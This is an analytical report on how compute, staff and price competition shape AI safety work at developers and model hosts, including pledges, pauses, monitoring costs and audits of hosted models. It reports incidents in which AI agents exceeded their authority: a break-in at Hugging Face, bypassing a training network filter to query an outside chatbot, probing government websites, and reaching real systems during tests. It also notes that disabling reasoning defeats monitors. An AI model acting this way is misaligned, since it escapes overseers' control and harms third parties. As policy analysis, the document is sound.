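OpenAI now aims to monitor reasoning in every workload that connects a model to tools, including training and tests. It wants to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and to page someone at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the teams cannot show within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they should pause the work. OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the company reconstructed this itself after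 it knew what to look for.

The plan makes false alarms more expensive. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees. Pausing an experiment on 5,000 chips for two hours costs another $30,000 at $3 per chip per hour. Researchers who lose work to false alarms may press for a higher threshold, just as a company does when it has too many flags to review.

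OpenAI wrote after the incident that preventing another would take "sustained investment". For Astra, it extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all customer use that involves tools, at a "significant compute cost", according to its safety overview. Anthropic's figure of roughly 1 percent is a poor guide to the size of that cost, because Anthropic's classifiers look for a few kinds of forbidden content, while a monitor for agents has to follow long series of actions, many of which look harmless on their own.

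## How safety work gains or loses compute and staff inside a developer

OpenAI had to find chips for monitoring when it began to monitor all customer use of Astra that involves tools. Managers at large developers make many decisions about which work gets chips, usually where outsiders cannot see them. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus gives more detail than usual about the money involved. A dispute at OpenAI over compute that the company promised in 2023 for safety research gives some idea of how managers decide when chips are short.

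### Sharing one pool of chips

Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" instead of giving each department its own chips (prospectus, quoted by Tom's Hardware). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the software that assigns this work to different kinds of chip at several cloud companies. Anthropic says the software took years of investment to build.

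Sharing chips between teams wastes less capacity, because one team's chips don't stand idle while another team waits. But safety researchers may have to compete for their chips again whenever capacity runs short. Shortages can come from suppliers as well as from customer demand. Anthropic warns that its cloud suppliers, which also sell their own AI products, could "prioritize their own compute needs".

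Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 27 for customers, 63 for capability research and 10 for safety. Customer demand then rises by a third, or 9 units. Interrupting a large training run is expensive because thousands of chips work on it together, while small safety experiments are easy to postpone. If safety absorbs the whole shortfall, it drops from 10 units to 1, losing 90 percent of its compute even though only 9 percent of the developer's total was reassigned. If capability research and safety instead shared the cut in proportion to their compute, safety would keep about 8.8 units.

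Safety work is likely to lose compute and staff to other uses because their value is visible sooner. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, so it earned about $6.80 for each dollar of serving costs. A capability experiment can produce a better benchmark score within days. A safety experiment may find nothing, and if it does prevent an accident, nobody sees that it did.

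Suppose a manager has $1 million worth of chips to assign. Using them to serve customers would bring in $6.8 million. Using them for a safety experiment would give a 2 percent chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause $500 million of damage, so the experiment is worth $10 million to society. If the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, the experiment is worth $1 million to the company. The manager would give the chips to customers even if she knew all these figures, and in practice she knows the revenue but has to guess the chance of finding a flaw and the damage it would cause. However, the $6.8 million figure assumes average revenue per dollar of chips, and an extra chip might earn much less. Customers also pay that much only because earlier research made the model good.

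Safety teams may come to depend more on chips. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". A team that relies on AI agents for its experiments cannot make up for a shortage of chips just by hiring people.

Investors may add to the pressure by watching the ratio of revenue to compute spending. Forlini reports that Anthropic wants to keep improving this ratio, which was 2.07 in the second quarter, on revenue of $11.6 billion and compute spending of $5.6 billion. If the company had spent 5 percent more on compute, all of it for safety, without earning more, the ratio would have been 1.97. Extra compute for capability research also lowers the ratio at first, but investors can expect it to produce revenue later.

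### What Anthropic's accounts show

Tom's Hardware used the prospectus to estimate how Anthropic divided its compute and infrastructure spending:

| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
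| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

At Anthropic, the share of compute that went to paying customers fell from 44 to 27 percent even as revenue rose fourteenfold. Training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent. Safety work there probably competes for chips mainly with capability research rather than with sales.

The breakdown contains no figure for safety. If safety received the 5 percent of the total that Gan assumed in the economic model described earlier, it would come to $448 million over the half-year. Anthropic could afford that. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. Its operating loss for the half-year was $693 million.

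The prospectus gives one figure for the cost of enforcing rules. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion; revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.8 billion. Anthropic keeps earning from such customers while it investigates them. Some may have broken only commercial terms, so the figure doesn't measure how much of Anthropic's income came from dangerous use.

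While chips are scarce, catching these customers sooner would cost Anthropic less than those sums suggest, because another customer can use the capacity that a blocked account frees. If demand fell, nobody would take the blocked customer's place, and Anthropic would still have to pay for most of the chips. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these compute commitments would squeeze the company's margins if demand slowed. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage and can cut their spending quickly.

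A slump would leave developers with spare chips, which would make safety experiments cheap to run. But falling income would give managers a reason to employ fewer testers and to be lenient with questionable customers.

Anthropic also tells investors that its safety precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept no such limits, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The same article reports that models less than six months old produced more than 80 percent of the latest quarter's revenue.

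By a rough calculation, releasing each new model a month late would have cost Anthropic at most about $2 billion in third-quarter revenue. Revenue grew by 45 percent that quarter, or about 13 percent a month. If all of that growth depended on new models, a month's delay would have reduced the quarter's revenue by about 12 percent. The real loss would probably be smaller, because customers also increase their use of older models and engineers may make up some of the time before release.

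Warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of how a company behaves, since they help protect it from lawsuits by investors. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose many risks. Anthropic warns that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. It also says it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Commercial pressure can affect these judgements even when budgets stay the same.

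Anthropic's directors have some legal freedom to resist cost pressure. The company is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of people its conduct affects and with its purpose of developing AI responsibly. The directors could cite this duty to defend an expensive delay. But the duty doesn't set a level of safety spending, and Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

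### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI said it was dedicating 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

The promise covered only compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so chips it bought later did not count. The announcement did not make clear whether OpenAI would reserve a fifth of those chips for all four years or provide a total equal to a fifth of one year's compute, which would be 5 percent a year if spread evenly.

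Under either reading, the team's share of the company's compute would shrink as the company grew. If total compute multiplies by *G* each year, a fixed amount that starts as a share *s* of the total falls to *s*/*G*^*t* after *t* years. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. The table uses 3 for *G*, although computing capacity doesn't grow at exactly the same rate as spending, and growth in 2023 may have been different.

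| Time since the promise | Share of all compute if OpenAI reserves a fifth of the 2023 chips | Share if it spreads a fifth of one year's compute over four years |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 5% |
| 10 months | 8% | 2% |
| 2 years | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 years | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". That month, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. In 2026, The New Yorker reported, based on people who had worked on the team or closely with it, that the team had actually received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute.

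If OpenAI meant to reserve a fifth of its 2023 chips, 1 to 2 percent was far too little, even after allowing for the company's growth. That share is close to what the more lenient reading would have required by May 2024. The people who spoke to Fortune and The New Yorker were in a position to know how much compute one team received, but they may not have known how much other teams used for related work.

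OpenAI based its defence on that other work. In a 2024 letter to US senators, it said it had always intended the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company, rather than one team. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement was about controlling superintelligent AI, a much narrower subject than safety.

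A broader definition of safety can make a promise to spend 20 percent of compute on it easy to keep. Suppose a company already uses 8 percent of its compute to filter customers' requests and 10 percent to train its models to refuse harmful ones. If it counts both as safety, it needs only another 2 percent, and researchers working on how to control future systems might get none of that. Proposals to require a set share of compute for safety also have to define what counts. OpenAI published no accounts for its promise, so outsiders could not check the team's complaint or the company's reply.

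### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Unlike OpenAI's promise, some later safety commitments mention competitors. In April 2025, the company revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more dangerous. A new clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised to lower its requirements only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to remain more protective than the other developer.

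The argument for such a clause is strongest when the danger is misuse. If a rival's unprotected model will help anyone plan a cyberattack, a strict filter at OpenAI sends some attackers to the rival and also refuses legitimate customers. The filter costs as much as before but prevents less harm.

The same argument fails when the danger is a model escaping its developer's control. Suppose a careless rival's model has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster and OpenAI's has a 0.5 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 2.5 percent. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until its own risk is also 2 percent, the total rises to about 4 percent. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out that change, but the company decides whether the condition is met.

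A clause like this also lets the least careful developer influence the others. If three companies protect their models equally well and one abandons its safeguards, the other two could weaken theirs considerably and still be more protective than that company.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safety measures. It had made the pledge in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy includes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which are goals that the company publishes and then grades itself against.

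Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. Developers with weaker protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Gan's results give this some support, because one developer's restraint reduced risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule did.

The result also supports critics of the change, since that restraint still cut the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that the pause pledge was the only commitment in the 2023 policy that bound the company, and that the rest described process. On this view, Anthropic gave up the pledge when keeping it became expensive. Investors valued the company at around $4 billion when it made the pledge. By October 2026, people familiar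 with the share sale expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Mint.

The timing fits the critic's view but does not prove it, because Anthropic also had more capable rivals by 2026, which strengthened its stated reason. Whatever the motive, a developer that will pause only when it has a clear lead is least likely to pause when competition is most intense. If two level developers both set this condition, neither pauses, even if both would prefer that both did. Each could instead promise to stop if the other also stops, but they would need a way to verify that the other had stopped.

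### What the companies stopped in 2026

Both companies nevertheless halted valuable work later that year. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the July break-in at Hugging Face. It held back its largest planned run until August 28. In September, it announced a wider halt to training, testing and other work that connected its most capable models to tools. Press Trust of India traced this pause to an agent that had bypassed a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

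Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic delayed pre-training a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its safeguards against model theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It also suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused riskier reinforcement learning after four of its models reached real computer systems during tests. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

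These decisions suggest that competition does not always override safety. Anthropic paused its riskier training in the third quarter, when, according to Mowshowitz, it was struggling against OpenAI, partly because customers were less impressed by its models. A company concerned only with the race would have been especially reluctant to slow down then.

The pauses may have cost less than they appear to, because chips in a shared pool can serve customers or run other experiments while a training run is paused. A company with more demand than capacity could even earn extra revenue for a few weeks, though it would still lose time on its next model. OpenAI probably had fewer other uses for its chips during its September halt, because the halt covered so many kinds of work.

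### Incidents, law, reputation and earlier promises

The break-in that Hugging Face disclosed is the best explanation for OpenAI's August pause in training. OpenAI paused within weeks of discovering that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. Reputation may have mattered too, because OpenAI could not have dealt quietly with a break-in that was already public. Existing law is a weaker explanation, since California's SB 53 does not require developers to stop training after an attack like this one.

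The September halt is harder to explain by the size of the harm, because OpenAI stopped more work even though an agent that sends questions to a chatbot does far less damage than a break-in. Perhaps its managers saw a second escape as evidence that their August repairs had failed, or perhaps a second public failure would have hurt the company more than the first. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, which fits both explanations.

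Anthropic's test suspensions also followed an incident. A third-party testing environment had stayed connected to the internet against instructions, and the models' sessions on outside systems lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic announced the suspensions at the end of August. The US Federal Trade Commission sent the company a formal demand for information in October, according to The Indian Express. That was too late to have caused the suspensions, but Anthropic may have expected regulators to take an interest. The suspensions also reduced one kind of safety work, because Anthropic learned less about its models' hacking abilities while the tests were stopped.

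Reports of the delay in pre-training mention no theft that might have prompted it. Anthropic's scaling policy had linked more dangerous models to stronger security since 2023, so this earlier commitment may have contributed to the delay. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to wait, because a thief could sell or copy a model that had been very expensive to develop. The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will give up time to protect its property, but weaker evidence that it would do so when only other people were at risk.

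GPT-6.1 Astra is different because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public could use the model, as safety testing is meant to ensure and the company's framework commits it to do. Commercial caution would have led to the same decision, since business customers are unlikely to want an agent that exceeds its authority. Shelving the model was also easier because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had released only weeks earlier.

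Protecting its reputation gives a developer only part of the incentive it needs to fund safety work, because one developer's accident can harm them all. Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careful developer pays the full cost of its safety work, but that work also protects its rivals' reputations.

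These cases probably overstate how often companies put safety first. A company has good reason to publicise a pause, and its prospectus has to disclose one that matters to investors, but nobody has to disclose that managers considered a pause and decided to carry on.

Reassigning staff is easier to reverse than missing a launch, but it can affect safety for longer than a two-week pause. In 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Assuming each engineer costs the company $1 million a year, the total is $150 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, so $150 million would cover less than a day and a half of that spending. Anthropic's larger sacrifice is the work these engineers would otherwise have done on new products.

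Security failures that year may have prompted the move, and so may customers, who notice when a service breaks down or leaks their data. Some of the engineers will make it harder for outsiders to steal a model or for an agent to escape from a test. Others may work on keeping Claude online, which is useful to paying customers but does little to reveal whether the model is dangerous.

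## How price competition affects companies that host models

A developer that sells access to its own model may be able to charge more if customers trust its name. A deployment provider that hosts an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek or Kimi K2, sells something its rivals can also offer without paying to train it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025, 23 companies offered the same popular DeepSeek model through AI Ping, a service that compares hosts and passes requests to them. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping.

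### Competing on price and speed

Customers can compare hosts' prices and speeds in a few minutes. Li and colleagues found that list prices for popular models were mostly close to the developer's own price, while speed varied much more. Some hosts were slow on fewer than 0.3 percent of requests, and others on almost 5 percent. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) found that some hosts on OpenRouter, another marketplace for models, charged up to thirty times as much as others for the same model.

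Marketplaces make it easy to switch between hosts. Li and colleagues calculated that, for about 1.5 million requests to the model Qwen3-32B, choosing among hosts cut the bill by 38 percent, from 7,355 to 4,577 yuan. They warn that the calculation does not prove the answers were equally good.

Thin margins make small savings attractive. Suppose a host charges 50 cents per million tokens and spends 45 cents serving them. A safety filter that raises the host's costs by 2 percent would reduce its profit by 0.9 cents, or 18 percent.

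### Savings that customers cannot easily see

Hosts can save a lot of memory by lowering a model's numerical precision, which is called quantization. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it needs two chips with 80 gigabytes each. At 8 bits it takes up 70 gigabytes and just fits on one chip. At 4 bits it takes up 35 gigabytes, which leaves room to serve more customers at once. Quantization changes the model slightly, and customers may not know the host has done it.

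A host can also send some requests to a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. If the host in the example does this for 10 percent of requests, using a model that costs a fifth as much to run, its costs fall by 8 percent, from 45 to 41.4 cents, and its profit rises from 5 to 8.6 cents.

| Saving | Possible effect on safety | How an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | The model may refuse different requests | Compare many answers with the original model's |
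| Shorter context (the amount of text the model can take in) | An agent may lose instructions from the start of a long task | Ask about the beginning of a very long text |
| Reasoning switched off | A monitor has no reasoning to read | Check how many tokens the model writes |
| Cheaper model for some requests | Nobody may have tested that model for this use | Look for answers the claimed model would rarely give |
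| No filter | Harmful requests reach the model | Send known attacks |
| Less review of abuse | Dangerous users keep their accounts for longer | Very hard without the host's records |

### Comparing a host's answers with the original model's

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for hidden changes. They send the same prompts to a host and to an original copy of the model, collect about ten answers to each prompt from both, and count the positions at which two answers have the same character. If *k* is that count, *P* and *P*′ are two answers from the original and *Q* and *Q*′ are two from the host, the distance between the services is

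average *k*(*P*, *P*′) + average *k*(*Q*, *Q*′) − 2 × average *k*(*P*, *Q*).

Suppose two answers from the original model match in 30 places on average, two from the host match in 32, and one from each match in 28. The distance is 30 + 32 − (2 × 28), or 6. If the host runs the original model with the same settings, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. The researchers compared the original with itself many times to see how large the distance could get by chance.

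In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints at nine companies. An endpoint is the address to which customers send requests for one model at one host. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the Llama models Meta released. The answers from Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original's about as much as those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect answers. Each test cost less than $1.

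The test does not show why the answers differ. A host might have lowered the precision, reused stored answers or made a mistake in its software. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that answers may also differ because hosts add their own instructions before the customer's message. According to Parikh, that study found that such instructions led Gao and colleagues' test to reject honest hosts 67 percent of the time. Some of the 11 endpoints may therefore have served the right model with added instructions.

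### The newest audits

Parikh identified models by their one-word answers to 96 requests such as "Name a smell", because different models tend to give different answers. In October 2026, an audit using this method cost $7.20 and matched 92 of 96 OpenRouter endpoints to their advertised models.

This does not show that hosts have become more faithful since 2024, because Parikh's method picks the closest of 94 known models, so a compressed or altered copy of the right model would usually pass. A second test compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model and found differences at 22 of the 96, but 18 of those still matched their advertised model.

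One endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was almost certainly serving Google's Gemma 4. Its answers were consistent with Gemma's, and it usually identified itself as Gemma. Models also split text into tokens differently. For three test messages, the endpoint charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens, as Gemma's hosts did, while other Maverick hosts charged for 15, 40 and 21.

The host told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official version, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts and had stopped listing the endpoint by October 20. On the day of the audit, OpenRouter chose the host for ten Maverick requests, and four returned that endpoint's token counts. A customer who had tested Maverick for safety could have been using another model without knowing it.

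Another endpoint probably served Kimi K2.5 with its reasoning turned off, although the older Kimi K2 would have given the same answers. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on at least 99 percent of requests at 11 of its 15 endpoints, on 38 percent at one, and on none at the other three. Turning reasoning off makes answers cheaper and faster, but leaves nothing for a reasoning monitor to check.

Substitution is harder to detect when a host replaces only some answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for the host's settings, and counts the answers that still look odd. In 13 of 16 simulated cases where a host replaced 10 percent of answers, the test had at least a 69 percent chance of detecting the substitution with 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16. For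 each of 26 apparently honest endpoints, it raised a false alarm in at most 7 percent of trials.

The same test failed completely in one of the 16 cases, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model and the requests used ordinary settings. Customers may be least likely to notice when a provider replaces a model with its predecessor, and the older release may also have weaker safeguards.

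Services also change after an audit. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes at 29 of 189 endpoints, which were checked hourly for more than four months. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out that providers may change a model to improve safety as well as to cut costs, often without notice. Customers therefore need to retest periodically to detect changes, some of which may be improvements.

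### Compression and refusals

Compressing a model by rounding its parameters could weaken its refusals even if it hardly affects other abilities. Rounding alters the parameters that produce refusals along with all the others, and a small change may be enough to make the model answer a request it would have narrowly refused. Rounding could also make the model refuse more often.

The audits give mixed, indirect evidence about how much compression matters. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantization, yet its endpoints passed all of Gao and colleagues' tests, so at least some compression has little visible effect. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the results before publication. Most of the endpoints that *API-TAIL* treats as honest also passed its test easily, although that group could include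 8-bit models.

Other findings suggest more caution. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, by the developer of the Kimi models, recommends a mathematics test with very long answers because short tests can miss the damage from quantization. A short test of refusals might likewise miss a problem that appears only late in a long conversation. Gao and colleagues found that training a model further on computer code changed how it continued encyclopedia articles. This shows that a change made for one purpose can affect unrelated behaviour, although the change was further training rather than compression.

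Measuring refusals directly requires a large set of harmful requests. Suppose the original model refuses 99 percent of them and the compressed version refuses 97 percent. The compressed version answers three times as many, but in a test of 100 requests, the original would answer one on average and the compressed version three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A tester needs about 760 requests for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

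Testers can include harmful requests when they audit a model reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell models such as GPT-5. It compared three of them with the official models on mathematics and science questions and on two sets of harmful requests. Such a comparison can reveal that the answers differ, but someone still has to read them to find out whether the reseller's version is more dangerous.

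### Faults that look like savings

Poor answers do not prove that a host is cutting costs. Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi, compares hosts by sending them 4,000 requests and checking how the model uses software tools. An agent's request to use a tool has to follow a fixed format, or the tool cannot read it. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives these results for one version of Kimi K2 in November 2025:

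| Host or software | Tool requests made | Share in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% |
| vLLM (free software for running models) | 1,325 | 76% |
| SGLang (free software for running models) | 1,269 | 73% |
| Baseten | 1,243 | 72% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% |

Baseten and Together did about as badly as the free software, which earns no profit. This suggests a shared technical cause rather than a decision to save money. A host that did badly with one version of Kimi could also do better with another. With a different version on the same day, Together's share was higher, at 85 percent, and DeepInfra's was lower, at 87 percent.

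vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains some of these faults. In the first test, only 218 of more than 1,200 expected tool requests worked. vLLM had dropped a marker that tells the model to begin its answer, had turned empty messages into stray text, and had rejected requests with slightly irregular labels. After engineers fixed the worst of these problems, about 1,000 requests worked.

More than 300 still failed, partly because the model sometimes tried to use tools that the customer had not offered in that request. Moonshot's own service has a component that prevents this, but vLLM lacked it. An agent that calls an image generator by mistake does little harm, but the missing component would matter more if a customer had withdrawn the agent's access to a payment tool.

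Developers have similar problems with their own models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses too often. The routing fault affected 16 percent of requests to one model in the worst hour, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.

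Anthropic denied that it had reduced model quality to save money. "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load," it wrote, in a passage Willison quotes in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*. Outsiders cannot fully check this, but broken code and misdirected requests are more typical of faults than of planned savings. The Decoder reports that the company also admitted it had taken too long to notice the problems.

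Cost pressure can make faults last longer, because a host saves money by not looking for them, even if nobody decides to lower quality. Kimi's full set of checks takes about 15 hours on 16 chips, or 240 chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, that is $720 per model. A host that ran the checks weekly on 100 models would spend about $3.7 million a year. The checks cover image reading, mathematics, programming and tool use, but not refusals, so a host could pass them all even if the model's safety behaviour had weakened.

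### What an uptime promise covers

Business customers may have a service agreement that typically promises a certain uptime and gives a credit towards a later bill if the service falls short. The credit is usually a share of the fee, so it doesn't depend on how much the customer loses.

Suppose a shop pays a host $5,000 a month to run its chatbot. The contract promises 99.9 percent uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and a 10 percent credit if the host misses that target. If the chatbot is down for three hours and the shop loses $20,000 in sales, the shop gets back $500, or 2.5 percent of its loss.

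If the host turns off its safety filter for three weeks, the chatbot stays online and the shop receives no compensation under the uptime promise. The same is true if the host lowers the model's precision or stops reviewing reports of abuse. A promise about response time could encourage a host to drop its filter, because filtering adds delay.

Uptime figures can also miss ordinary failures. Li and colleagues found hosts that reported success while returning an empty answer or an error message. If a contract measures uptime by those success reports, the host meets its target even though the customer received nothing useful.

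### What compute providers can see and do

Compute providers could check on hosts and developers that rent their chips, but they see little of what happens inside a customer's software. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) conclude that billing and hardware data probably let providers measure how much compute a customer uses and distinguish training from inference. Without access to the customer's code and data, providers cannot tell what data a developer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

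Heim and colleagues want compute providers to maintain security, check customers' identities, keep records of large customers' compute use, verify what those large customers are doing, and cut off customers who break the rules. Banks and airlines already do similar work for governments, such as identity checks.

These proposals would do little about a careless host. They cover very large workloads, costing tens of millions of dollars or more, and exclude services that offer ready-made models. A compute provider might know that a host is running a model for many users, but not who those users are or whether the host filters their requests. Compute providers also compete with each other, so a customer that dislikes the checks can rent chips elsewhere. Heim and colleagues therefore want many countries to adopt the same rules.

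In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for compute providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Heim and colleagues list other legal duties that already applied to compute providers, including reporting child sexual abuse material and protecting personal data. None of these duties requires a provider to check a model's refusals or a host's monitoring, and neither does California's SB 53, because its duties fall on frontier developers.

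### Dividing responsibility between developer, host and customer

Suppose a bank builds an assistant on a hosted open-weight model, and the assistant helps a fraudster write convincing messages to the bank's customers. The developer had tested the model at full precision with its own filter, but the host compressed the model and left out the filter. The bank assumed the developer's published test results still applied, and nobody tested the system the fraudster used.

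The host is best placed to prevent this because only the host knows exactly what it is running. But if the bank's customers bear the loss, the host has little reason to spend more on preventing it. The provider in Tsoy's model has a similar incentive problem because it receives only part of the benefit of its safety training.

A contract could give the host a stronger reason. The bank could require the host to state the model's version, precision, context length, reasoning setting, and any added instructions and filters, and to give notice before changing them. The contract could also set a deadline for acting on reports of abuse, and let the bank run its own tests and leave with a refund if the service differs from the description. A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms. A small firm that buys through a marketplace probably cannot, but it can at least choose a named host instead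 of letting the marketplace pick one for each request.

Public tests would help smaller customers. Kimi plans to keep a public ranking of hosts, and it gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find faults before customers do. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides free software from a Tencent laboratory for checking hosted models. Adding several hundred harmful requests to such tests would show how refusals differ between hosts, and Parikh's $7.20 audit suggests that this would cost little.

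Hosts could cheat on a public test by recognising its questions and sending only those to the genuine model. Parikh suggests keeping some questions secret and changing them regularly. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work showing that a host could also train a weaker model to imitate the answers an auditor expects. Mathematical proofs that a host ran the right model would be harder to fake, but Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one result from a very small model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a form of verifiable computation intended to add very little overhead.

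Even a perfect proof of which model produced an answer would not show how a host handles abuse. If a customer keeps asking for help with break-ins, an outside tester cannot see whether anyone at the host reads the alerts or closes the account. To find out, an auditor would need the host to keep records of alerts, response times and closed accounts, and to share them.

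## Spending floors, compute shares and ring-fenced budgets

A host's records might show that it employs too few people to review abuse reports, but someone still has to make it hire more. An input rule does this directly by requiring a company to spend or supply a minimum amount. Whoever writes such a rule has to define which spending counts, set the minimum, decide who checks the accounts, and say what happens to unspent money.

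### Allowances and one-way accounts

Utilities have long dealt with unspent money because regulators approve in advance how much they may collect from customers. Suppose a regulator lets a gas company collect $100 million for pipeline inspections and the company spends only $70 million. Under a plain allowance, the company keeps the remaining $30 million, while under a one-way account it returns that money to customers. The account is called one-way because customers do not pay more if the company overspends.

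In the multitask model, a one-way account removes the reward for saving on inspections, so managers gain nothing by moving the money elsewhere. This keeps the money for inspections but doesn't ensure their quality, since the company could spend the full $100 million on inspectors who miss most of the cracks. As with cost reimbursement, the company also has little reason to look for a cheaper method.

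A developer could not keep the savings it made under a one-way account. This would be a serious drawback for AI monitoring, where some of the largest savings have done no obvious harm. If such an account had covered classifier compute, Anthropic would have paid for the research behind its cheaper classifiers and kept none of the saving.

A rule for AI developers would also need a provision for unspent money. A utility's customers paid for the inspections through their bills, so the regulator can return the money to them, but an AI developer pays for tests out of its general revenue or its investors' money. The rule could require the developer to give the unspent money to outside testers or do the missing work later.

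Letting a developer make up missed safety compute later is risky when its total compute is growing quickly. Suppose a developer with 100 units of compute is required to spend 5 on safety but supplies them six months late. If its total has doubled by then, those 5 units are only 2.5 percent of its compute. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge similarly shrank as a share of the company's growing compute. A rule can avoid this by setting the amount a developer must make up as a share of its compute at the time it catches up.

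### PG&E before and after San Bruno

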